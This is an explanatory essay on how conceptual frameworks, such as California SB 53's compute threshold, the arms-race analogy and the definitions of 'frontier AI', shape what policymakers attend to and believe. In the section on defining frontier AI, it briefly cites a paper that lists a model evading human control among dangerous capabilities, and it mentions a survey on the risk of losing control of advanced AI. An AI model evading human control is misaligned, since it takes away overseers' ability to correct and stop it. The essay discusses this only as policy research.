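# How conceptual frameworks shape what policymakers believe about frontier AI

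## What a conceptual framework is and how it reaches policymakers

A conceptual framework is a definition, threshold, level scale, analogy or diagram that people use to sort a subject and decide which of its features matter. Policymakers (legislators, ministers, regulators, officials and their staff) rely on such frameworks for artificial intelligence because few of them study an AI system directly. Researchers, companies and expert committees create the frameworks. Lawmakers then copy some of them into statutes, where a researcher's shorthand phrase can determine which companies have which legal duties.

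A California official deciding whether the state's law on advanced AI, SB 53, covers a new model may have little to go on. The official has a definition and a threshold. A "foundation model" is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a briefing for a hearing that September. It becomes a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Later rounds of training count towards that total, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide. The official may well also have a chart, such as the trend line in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the best score on an index of AI ability. Google's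 Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores about 154 on that index.

Any general-purpose chatbot meets the definition, so whether SB 53 covers a model depends on the number of operations, which the developer may not have published. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study behind the law, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. Epoch AI's data give each model's score, date and maker but not its number of operations, and a high score has no legal effect under SB 53. An official who looks at the chart first will probably assume that a record-breaking model falls under the law, and could be wrong.

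An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, instead of on rules written by a programmer. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on enormous amounts of text or other data, comparing its output with the desired output, and adjusting the weights slightly. The total arithmetic this takes is called training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Developers usually follow the main training run with fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others.

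A capability evaluation measures what a finished model can do. Testers give the model tasks and score the results, often with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that lets them compare models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models score near the top and the test no longer separates them. They addressed this with a statistical method that puts many models and many tests on one scale. Training compute measures only the computation used to build a model, so a rule about compute does not settle questions about capability, and a rule about capability does not settle questions about compute.

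### Five kinds of framework

A definition sorts things by listing properties, as California's three conditions for a foundation model do. A threshold sorts them by a stated value or condition above which a duty applies, such as 10²⁶ operations, or the $500 million in annual revenue that turns a "frontier developer" into a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties. A level scale sorts them into several ranked or numbered categories, such as the six levels of driving automation, Level 0 to Level 5. A diagram sorts them by position on a page, as Epoch AI's trend line does by placing newer models higher.

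An analogy applies conclusions from a familiar case to a new one. Bommasani and colleagues compared AI developers with the tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. The comparison suggests compulsory disclosure as a remedy, and legislators on the Assembly committee were given it in their briefing as a reason for SB 53's reporting rules. It is apt in that AI developers know most about their own models. But the tobacco companies hid an established finding, whereas Bommasani and colleagues note that experts disagree about how probable severe harms from AI are, and disclosure can reveal only what a company has found out.

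Lawmakers combine these kinds of framework. California's definition of "frontier model" includes a threshold, and people who use the term tend to remember either the threshold or the rest of the definition.

### What a number on a category means

The 10²⁶ in SB 53 and the 2 in "Level 2" are both numerals, but they support quite different conclusions. The standard account of the difference comes from the psychologist Stevens (1946). *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* defines measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and it distinguishes scales by how far the numerals can be changed without losing the information they carry.

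On a nominal scale, the numerals are only names. Stevens's example is the numbering of football players, whose shirts would identify them just as well if any two swapped numbers. An ordinal scale, such as the scale of mineral hardness, records only order. Relabeling its first three grades 1, 5 and 40 would lose no information, so an average of such grades is wrong to the extent that the steps between them are unequal. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity, but the zero is a convention. Celsius converts to Fahrenheit by a rule of the form x′ = ax + b, and 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero, and its units convert only by multiplication, x′ = ax, as when inches become feet.

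Training compute is measured on a ratio scale, so a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations used exactly twice as much computation as one trained with 10²⁶. This does not establish that the model is twice as dangerous, or more dangerous at all, because the scale measures computation and the law is concerned with harm. Epoch AI's headline finding is that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the previous two. This compares two differences, so it requires an interval scale, on which a ten-point gain represents the same amount of progress at 100 as at 150.

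Numbering causes more trouble for categories than for quantities, because numerals imply an order that the categories may not have. For instance, the Assembly committee's briefing uses three groups of AI risk from an international report: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses. These are different kinds of risk, but if they were labelled Risk 1, Risk 2 and Risk 3, some readers would assume that the third was the most serious or the first the most urgent, even though nobody had argued for either.

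Statisticians have disputed Stevens's scheme from the start. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complained that software designers were using it to guide the choice of statistical methods while ignoring decades of criticism. Stevens himself had conceded that averaging ordinal data, though improper under his scheme, often leads to fruitful results. The dispute matters less to someone reading a policy document, who only needs to ask whether the numbers would work just as well if two of them were swapped.

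### Framing, classification, boundary objects and performativity

Four ideas from the social sciences help to explain how frameworks affect the people who use them. The first is framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of something and making them more salient (easier to notice and remember) in a way that promotes a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. For example, the Cold War frame in American news defined a foreign civil war as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them, and recommended support for the other side. Frames also direct attention away from whatever they leave out. But a frame does not always influence readers, who bring their own ideas to the text, and experiments have been needed to establish when it does. A framework such as a threshold is not itself a frame, but it usually contains one, as when a limit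 on training compute presents AI danger as a matter of size.

The main text on classification is Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999), which treats a classification system as a set of boxes for putting things in so that some kind of work can proceed. Ideally the boxes follow one consistent principle, never overlap, and leave nothing out, but Bowker and Star had never seen a working system that met all three conditions. More broadly, they argue that every category "valorizes some point of view and silences another", which they regard as unavoidable but still an ethical choice. For example, by 1930 the international list of causes of death classed an adult's starvation as a misfortune and a child's as homicide, so the category determined whether anyone was to blame for deaths that looked the same.

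People can also share a category without agreeing on what it means. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early years of a zoology museum in Berkeley, where scientists, amateur collectors, administrators and a wealthy patron worked together for very different reasons. They cooperated through "boundary objects", such as species and the terrain of California, which were "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but robust enough for everyone to recognise. "Frontier model" is now a similarly shared term, which researchers use for the best current models and lawyers define by a count of operations. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, Star later objected that others had kept the flexible meaning of her idea and neglected the rest, above all the movement back and forth between a loose shared version and the precise versions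 that each group needs for its own work. This movement matters for AI law, where someone eventually has to replace the loose term with a precise one.

Performativity is the tendency of a description to bring about the state of affairs it describes. The term goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie applied it to finance, where he asked whether traders who use a pricing model push real prices closer to the model. Critics accept that economists help to build markets, but deny that anyone has shown markets coming to match economic theory. A modest version occurred in California when legislators defined "large frontier developer", which had not been a kind of company before. By July 2026, the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advised companies to run a "threshold analysis" to find out whether the law applies to them, and to start building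 the internal governance it requires. Companies now organise departments around the category. It is harder to tell whether the category also leads them to build the sort of model it describes.

### From expert report to statute

A framework usually starts in an expert committee or a company paper, then passes through a press release or speech, a bill, briefings for legislators, and a statute, though the order varies. The governor signed SB 53 less than four months after the experts' final report, and part of the framework was lost at most stages.

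In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill covering models that took 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. He then asked three prominent figures from universities and a think tank to lead a working group, which published its final report in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote it, described frontier models as the most capable foundation models, a definition that shifts as the technology advances. They called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", agreed that no single metric is adequate, and urged policymakers to keep the power to change the metric as well as the threshold value.

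The governor's office announced the report in a press release as a framework to help policymakers "provide guardrails on the frontier of AI development" (Governor of California, 2025). That phrase leaves out any doubts about metrics. An earlier California Legislature analysis of the bill was also imprecise. It treated "foundation" and "frontier" models as the same thing, the largest and most powerful systems being built, although the working group had defined frontier models as a small subset of foundation models.

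For the September hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave members a long quotation from the experts' report on why a single metric is inadequate. A few lines later, it gave them the single computing threshold that now defined a frontier model. The committee's examples of frontier models include DeepSeek's R1, which the working group had also listed, but R1 almost certainly falls outside the legal definition. DeepSeek's published figures for the model R1 is built on are 37 billion active parameters (weights in use at any one step) and 14.8 trillion training tokens (fragments of text). At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, these figures imply about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

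The same briefing makes a small error that shows how technical meaning can get lost on the way to policymakers. In its account of SB 1047, it expands FLOP as floating-point operations "per second", which measures how fast a machine runs, but the bill's threshold counts the total operations used to train a model. The source of a company's claim can also become less visible. The briefing's evidence that OpenAI's o3 model beat human experts on some tests is OpenAI's own launch announcement, which is identified only in a footnote.

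The last amendments to SB 53 mostly removed power from the bill. SB 1047 would have created a board able to update which models it covered, and earlier versions of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General adjust its scope. Legislators removed that power and had the Department of Technology recommend changes instead. They also dropped independent audits, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The amendments were published less than a week before the hearing, and the committee warned that some advocates might not have caught up with them. Newsom signed the bill on September 29. The opening findings of the enacted law, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), name the working group, and lawyers regard the law as partly the group's product, as in Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve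 as a Model* (2025).

Companies can bring their own concepts into policy more directly. SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and comply with the document it publishes, so the state enforces categories that the company wrote.

### Directed attention, lock-in and obsolescence

Directed attention, the effect closest to framing, means that people notice the features a framework names and overlook the rest. Newsom raised this problem when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored where people would use a system, for example in critical decisions or with sensitive data. A year later he signed a law that used the same compute threshold of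 10²⁶.

The threshold probably survived from SB 1047 to SB 53 because the duties attached to it had shrunk. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, while SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so covering the wrong model matters less. Lock-in, where a framework persists because it has become hard to change even though a better one exists, is a less likely explanation. Bowker and Star describe standards in general as slow and expensive to change, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that early policy choices can set the path for later ones. But in 2025 no California law yet depended on the threshold, so legislators could easily have picked another. Changing it is harder now that companies have organised themselves around it and only a new act can move it.

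A framework becomes obsolete when it no longer fits the systems it was made to classify, which can happen even if a statute's wording doesn't change. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments published by the Institute for Law & AI under the title *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, singled out numerical thresholds as "particularly at risk of becoming obsolete". Better algorithms get more ability out of each operation, and distillation, which trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs, transfers ability without repeating the original training expense. The Assembly committee accepted the point, noting that the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm may fall. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on whether to change the definition are due by January 1, 2027.

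## Evidence that framing changes what policymakers attend to

The claim that frameworks shape AI policy is a causal claim, and it depends on three premises:

1. Policymakers lack independent knowledge of AI.
2. A frame selects which features of AI they see.
3. They act on what they see.

If all three hold, the people who supply the frames have some control over the law. Researchers have fairly good evidence that officials know little about AI, and have run one large experiment on what catches legislators' attention. They have almost no evidence on whether a frame has ever changed an official's vote on AI. Nearly all of this research comes from the United States.

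### How much officials know about AI

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials of American counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 2023, with just over 500 respondents each time. 30% felt adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 52% felt inadequately informed. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict. These are self-assessments, and 57% of the officials did not expect to face decisions about AI in the next few years, so they had little reason to read up on it.

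Members of Congress face such decisions with few technical advisers of their own. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, while Germany kept its equivalent. Kosar, who studies Congress, points out in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that members could fund expert support agencies at any level they liked but don't seem to want to.

Many officials now consult chatbots. In a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the research firm Penta Group, 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 (Hawkins, 2026, *AI use surges among policymakers*). That puts AI level with experts and web searches. Six in ten respondents use it at least once a day, most often for background research, according to Axios. A chatbot may well give an official better facts than a lobbyist would, but it is hardly an independent source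 on AI policy. Its answers derive from published text that already contains the common frames, and its maker is often a company that an AI law would regulate.

Democratic state lawmakers share bill language and information about industry lobbying in a private group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026). The chat's members have therefore adopted the word "frontier", even though experts dispute what it covers.

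### Definitions in policy documents

A definition is a simple example of how a frame selects features. In earlier work on surveillance technology in Seattle, Krafft, Young and colleagues had found that government employees did not count automated licence-plate readers as AI. For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), they asked 98 AI researchers, and 80% agreed that the readers were AI. An official with the narrower definition could apply an AI law in good faith and never examine the readers.

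Krafft and colleagues compared the two groups more broadly using a textbook scheme that separates definitions based on human thought or behaviour from those based on ideal performance, such as accomplishing a specified goal. Of the 18 researchers who wrote their own definition, 72% used the ideal kind. In a second survey of 86 researchers, 65% picked an ideal-type example as the best definition. The team then coded 40 policy documents from 2017 to 2019. Of the definitions in these documents, 57% compared AI with humans, and 15 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. A cruder check, a search for the word "human", gave 62% for the documents and 28% for the researchers.

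This finding reflects conditions in 2019, when machines with broadly human abilities were hypothetical. Krafft and colleagues worried that defining AI by its likeness to humans would draw regulators towards future technology and away from systems already in use. Today's chatbots fit both that kind of definition and one based on technical function. Lawmakers have also moved towards technical definitions, such as California's definition of a foundation model, which does not mention human intelligence.

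The documents came from companies and campaign groups as well as governments, so they are better evidence of what policymakers read than of what they believed. Newer work has the same difficulty. *Regulating AI* (2026), which analysed committee reports on AI from American states, acknowledges that without interviews the policymakers' personal views "remain unknown".

### An experiment on 7,300 state legislators

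In a late 2021 experiment, Schiff and Schiff, who direct a research lab on AI governance at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator got one of six messages at random, along with an invitation to a webinar on AI. The control message gave only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website.

Some of the other messages told a story, such as the growing competition between the US and China or the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition, while others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The messages also varied by issue, with some covering the economic and geopolitical side of AI and others the social and ethical side. Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended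 it.

Stories raised engagement by 30% over the control message, and expert information did just as well. This surprised Schiff and Schiff, because many people in AI policy call for more expertise. They found no effect from the choice of issue, and this held for both parties. Engagement was higher overall in legislatures with more staff and resources, and among legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI.

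The study's design is strong because random assignment rules out keener legislators seeking out the stories, the sample is the whole population, and the outcome is what legislators did rather than what they told a pollster. But the 30% increase compares a message about AI with a message about a think tank, so it mainly shows that legislators respond to having something to read. The increase is also relative, so if 10 of every 100 legislators had engaged with the control message, 13 would have engaged with the message about AI.

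The comparison between the economic and ethical messages bears most directly on framing, and it showed no visible effect on engagement. The frame could still have had a large effect on belief. Two legislators might be equally likely to click, one on a story about China and the other on a story about a wrongful arrest, but the first may come away wanting more spending on research and the second a ban on facial recognition. Click counts would not capture that difference. Some of the clicks probably came from staff, who handle much of a legislator's mail. Each legislator also got only one message, whereas in an ordinary week they would hear several frames from people who disagree.

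Researchers at Penn State ran five similar randomised trials on substance-use policy, sending between 5,946 and 11,212 emails in each. Penn State summarised the main result in the title *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*. The researchers wrote only to "legislative champions", people who had already spoken or legislated on the subject, so the trials are weaker evidence about legislators who are new to an issue.

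### Who leads attention in Congress

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examines a more natural setting than emails from researchers. It draws on 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. It uses keyword lists to identify three frames. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of growth and productivity, the competition frame as a contest with China, and the ethics frame as a matter of bias, rights and safety. A message could count towards more than one frame.

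Schiff totalled the messages by week and tested whether a rise in one group's messages went with a rise in another's. Because two growing series will seem related even if they are unrelated, Schiff used ARIMA, a time-series method that accounts for how each series depends on its own past. The table gives the estimated change in the second group's weekly output, relative to its average, when the first group's output rises by one standard deviation, a typical-sized swing. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect.

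| Subject of messages | Public to Congress | Congress to public | *New York Times* to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22.4% (p = 0.003) | 2.4% (p = 0.002) | 13.1% (p = 0.024) |
| Ethics | 13.1% (p = 0.149) | 2.8% (p = 0.161) | 13.6% (p = 0.079) |
| Innovation | 20.2% (p = 0.015) | 1.7% (p = 0.042) | 18.0% (p = 0.012) |
| Competition | 3.7% (p = 0.733) | 1.4% (p = 0.694) | 3.7% (p = 0.736) |

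Congress followed the public's lead but had little influence on the public. A second model, which included all three groups at once and the effects of the previous two weeks, gave similar results. The effects are small, since a 22.4% increase is about one and a half extra congressional tweets a week.

Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress only when it talks about AI in general or about innovation, and has no special influence on ethics. This may be too strong. The ethics estimate is more than half the size of the innovation estimate, and Congress sent only 413 tweets with an ethics frame in three years, so the data could easily have missed a real effect. The p-values, 0.015 for innovation and 0.149 for ethics, do not establish that the two effects differ.

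The competition estimate is close to zero, yet competition rose from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about a quarter over the three years. If members of Congress didn't get the frame from the public, Schiff suggests that they may have looked to experts on geopolitics and the military. Ethics rose even further, from almost nothing to about half. Schiff warns against treating any of these estimates as causal, because a single news event could prompt both the public and Congress to tweet about AI in the same week.

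Tweeting is also a low-effort form of attention. Moreno and Aaronson compared formal public consultations on AI in the US, Australia and Colombia and found that fewer than 1% of citizens took part. Governments rarely showed whether the comments had affected the final decision, according to *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025), a George Washington University press release.

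### How an analogy becomes a policy

An analogy draws policymakers' attention to a topic and also suggests a remedy from the familiar case. *AI is Like…*, Maas's literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies for AI and what each tends to emphasise. People who think of AI as a product turn to product-safety rules, while those who think of it as a weapon worry about proliferation.

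Maas argues that analogies affect what engineers build, what academics study, which issues reach the agenda, how policymakers see their options, and how legislatures and courts apply the law. For example, lawyers have compared autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals, and each comparison has different consequences for whether the weapons are legal. The American military's treatment of the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of war like land and sea, supported the creation of US Cyber Command.

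The effects of framing have limits. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Readers of the virus version gave more weight to public-health remedies, but a majority still preferred law and order, though a smaller one than among readers of the beast version. Campaigns that emphasized gruesome injuries helped ban blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, but similar language about "killer robots" has achieved less.

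The AI arms race is probably the analogy that has mattered most. It compares AI competition to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each armed because the other did. China takes the place of the Soviet Union, advanced chips and models that of missiles, and a lead in AI that of military superiority. A policymaker who accepts this comparison has ready remedies, such as spending more and denying the rival key technology, but shared safety rules start to seem naive, because in a Cold War one side's gain is the other's loss.

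Boine's 2026 essay *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* traces how the analogy spread. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned lab DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that spurred the American space programme. By October 2018 *Wired* was warning of an "AI Cold War".

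The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, issued its final report in 2021. The commissioners conceded that the United States and China were not in parallel lanes as in the space race, but Boine finds the Cold War comparison throughout their report. They recommended federal money for domestic chip production, and in 2022 Congress provided $52 billion in subsidies.

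Boine argues that the story of an AI race was self-reinforcing. China's 2017 plan did not mention the United States, and a few months earlier Canada had published an AI strategy that also aimed for global leadership. Americans nevertheless treated the Chinese plan as a challenge and responded with restrictions, or with leaked proposals for them. These probably pushed China to become self-reliant in technology, which looked like racing to policymakers in Washington. If Boine is right, talk of a race helped to start one, which is performativity in the strong sense.

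The evidence is a sequence of events, and most steps have another explanation. China's plan did aim at world leadership, whatever it left unsaid about the United States. American dependence on chip factories in Taiwan, 110 miles from the mainland, would have been a strategic weakness even if nobody had mentioned Sputnik. Crediting the analogy with an effect would require knowing what Congress would have done without it. Schiff's data fit Boine's account, since the competition frame grew in Congress during the same years, but they cannot show whether the analogy caused the worry or only named it.

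Boine's second case, the European Union's AI Act, is better evidence of selection because we can compare the law with what it missed. Its drafters began work around 2020, after several scandals over biased or faulty algorithms, including a hiring tool that marked down women and a Dutch system that wrongly accused families of benefit fraud. The Act's list of high-risk uses closely follows those scandals. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the drafters turned to researchers who feared very powerful future systems and adopted a rule from them based on training compute.

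Neither framing covers companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance and can harm vulnerable teenagers. These chatbots run on fairly small models and fall outside the listed uses, so they may escape the strictest rules in both parts of the Act. Timing may explain part of this gap, since few people were discussing companion chatbots in 2020.

### Whether officials follow frames or choose them

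Officials sometimes change position because of what someone tells them. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) reports field experiments that measured the positions legislators took on policy, which are much closer to decisions than clicks are. As Zelizer explains in the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the approach is to give randomly chosen legislators information about a bill and see whether their positions change. The interview's introduction also mentions research on legislators who join a new committee in the middle of a term. Colleagues who usually cosponsor bills with them start to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects, presumably because they trust someone better informed. These studies concern information and cues, and information can change a position even when the frame has no effect.

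The rival explanation is that officials already know what they want and choose a frame that supports it. The strongest evidence for this comes from Hatz and colleagues, whose surveys found that Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar risks and benefits from AI but wanted different policies. In 2023, 84% of the Democrats and 68% of the Republicans thought government should regulate AI. If officials simply acted on the features of AI they noticed, similar expectations should have led to similar policy preferences.

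Party does not explain everything. Republican support for regulation was only 43% in 2022, before ChatGPT, and a 25-point rise in a year is hard to attribute to settled convictions. Hatz and colleagues note that they cannot rule out other causes from the same period. Political pressure is an obvious candidate, because state legislators take their priorities partly from national politicians and constituents, especially engaged partisans, according to CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025).

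*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, shows legislators choosing frames for a 2019 Idaho bill on the software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents replied that this was speculation. The sponsor, Representative Chaney, then argued for transparency instead, because nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. Legislators removed the requirement that the software be free from bias, and the amended bill passed unanimously. An important backer was the trade association for bail insurers, whose members lose business when defendants go free without bail.

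Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for a related tactic, attaching an issue to the policy area with the most favourable politics. In Colorado, a 2021 bill against discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill on facial recognition covered schools as well as the police, and academics testified for it. It won support from some people who had opposed the insurance bill.

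The Idaho case fits both explanations. Chaney's switch was strategic, but it made sense only if the new argument would persuade colleagues, so the frame could be a tool for the sponsor and still influence everyone else. That influence is hard to isolate because the bill changed along with the argument. Opponents may have voted for the bill because it now demanded less.

Recent surveys of officials do not settle whether framing changes what policymakers attend to. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) presents a survey by the think tank IST on how respondents weigh the risk of losing control of advanced AI against the strategic need to deploy it. Like Penta Group's survey, it records officials' views at one moment, so it does not show how they formed those views.

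### A study that could separate the two explanations

To isolate the effect of framing, researchers would have to vary the frame while holding the facts constant, and know each official's position in advance. They could record legislators' votes and views a few months ahead, then randomly assign them to three groups that receive the same facts about a real bill. One group's briefing would present the bill as part of a contest with China, another's would present it as protection for people whom AI might harm, and the third group would get only a list of the facts. Researchers would then record each legislator's vote on the bill and, to measure belief, ask them to describe the problem in their own words. Repeating the questions some months later would show whether any change lasted.

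If frames change minds, legislators should move towards the remedy their briefing suggests, even if they initially opposed it. If legislators mostly use frames to support positions they already hold, they should repeat the language of a briefing that suits them, ignore one that does not, and vote as they would have anyway. Another group could choose which briefing to read, which would show how much officials seek out frames that match their existing views.

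Researchers should also directly test the rival explanation, that a legislator's position determines which frame they choose. They could randomly assign legislators to argue for or against a bill, then let them choose a frame. If the two sides chose different frames, the assigned position would be the cause, because only chance decided who argued which side.

The main obstacle is sample size. Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 legislators about their survey, and 129 offices responded. Split into two groups, a sample that size could reliably detect only a gap of about 25 percentage points or more (with an 80% chance of detection, a 5% significance level, and support near one half). Detecting a five-point gap would take about 3,100 responses, or more than 40% of all state legislators in the country. A study within a single legislature, like Zelizer's, would be more practical. Researchers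 could brief the same legislators on many bills and randomly choose a frame each time, which would give them several comparisons per legislator.

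## Defining "frontier AI"

Researchers and governments have used four main terms for the AI models they think need special attention: "foundation model", "frontier AI", "dual-use foundation model" and "general-purpose AI". *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review for the Institute for Law & AI, found 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI and reports that people often use such terms interchangeably. But the terms cover different models, so whether a company has duties under a bill could depend on which term the bill uses.

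### Where the terms came from

A large team at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). They applied it to any model "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Their examples included GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and BERT, a language model that Google had added to its search engine. A program trained only to recognise spam falls outside the definition.

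The Stanford team wanted a name that people outside machine learning would understand. They rejected "language model" as too narrow, and "general-purpose model" because it hides the fact that such a model is unfinished until someone adapts it. "Foundation" also conveyed the main danger, that any flaw in the base model passes to everything built on it. The definition does not depend on size, novelty or harm, so BERT will remain a foundation model no matter how old it gets.

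Two years later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) added danger to the definition. It defined frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models" that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety", such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. The paper proposed that governments set safety standards for these models, make developers register and report on them, and perhaps license them.

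They wrote "could" because many of their proposed rules would apply before anyone knew a new model's capabilities. In July 2023 they thought no released model was yet dangerous enough, so they advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models might be, and to identify those models at first by training compute. They admitted that the definition was too imprecise to use in law.

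Anderljung and colleagues also left narrow models out of their definition, even dangerous ones. One of their examples was a drug-discovery system that researchers had told to look for highly toxic molecules. It found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They reasoned that the makers of such a system intend the harm or can at least foresee it, so more targeted laws should cover these models.

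The phrase "frontier AI" is older than the 2023 paper, although Jack Stilgoe, a British advocate of responsible AI, said that OpenAI had coined it. Four of the paper's 24 authors did list an affiliation with OpenAI. *Frontier AI* (2023), a Making Science Public blog post, traces the phrase to news reports from 2018, several of them Chinese, in which it simply meant advanced research. The 2023 paper seems to have been the first to define it properly.

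President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" to decide which developers had to report to the federal government. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, another Institute for Law & AI paper, reproduces the definition. A model had to have broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters, and strong performance at tasks that pose "a serious risk to security". A model that someone could easily modify to perform that well also counted, and safeguards added by the developer did not exempt a model. As a stopgap, the order based the reporting requirement on the number of operations used in training, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

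European lawmakers chose "general-purpose AI model" for the EU's AI Act, a term that covers roughly what Stanford meant by "foundation model". The strictest duties apply to a subset "with systemic risk", which the Act identifies mainly by comparison with the most advanced models. The European Commission can also consider how many people and businesses use a model, a factor that none of the American definitions include. Anderljung and colleagues avoided "general-purpose AI" so that readers wouldn't confuse their narrower category with the EU's.

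### How governments adopted "frontier AI"

Less than three weeks after Anderljung and colleagues published their paper, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft launched an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Its launch definition covered models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excludes every existing model.

The British government announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its definition of frontier AI came almost word for word from a blog post by three people who co-wrote the 2023 paper. The new name narrowed the taskforce's subject from all broadly trained models to the few that might be very dangerous.

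The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, changed the definition again, to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This wording doesn't mention danger. It covers the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude but not AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, or the image generator DALL·E 3, because neither can do such a wide variety of tasks.

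The voluntary safety commitments made at the Seoul summit in 2024 used almost the same definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) gives the Seoul version, which covers "models or systems" and so includes a model combined with other software. In 2025, the California report by Bommasani and colleagues again based its definition on Stanford's term. Although the Stanford paper and the California report share a first author, several of the more than 60 people and organisations that commented on the report's draft were confused by its use of "frontier AI", "foundation models" and "artificial general intelligence" for related things. Others liked having separate terms.

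The Frontier Model Forum has since replaced its launch definition. For membership purposes, *Our mission* counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum says it made this rule broad so that more companies could contribute.

### The problem with a relative definition

The Bletchley definition is relative because it compares a model with the others that exist at the time. Suppose, as a simplification, that a single number *c* measures a model's capability. Let *F(t)* be the capability of the best model at time *t*, and let *d* be the level at which a model can contribute to severe harm. The definition counts a model as frontier AI if *c* ≥ *F(t)*, but the model is dangerous if *c* ≥ *d*.

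If "frontier AI" is defined relative to the best current models, the threshold rises whenever someone releases a better one, while an old model's capability stays about the same. As long as the threshold is below the level of capability needed to do severe harm, the rules burden models that cannot do such harm. Once the threshold passes that level, models that fall between the two are dangerous but outside the category, and their number grows over time.

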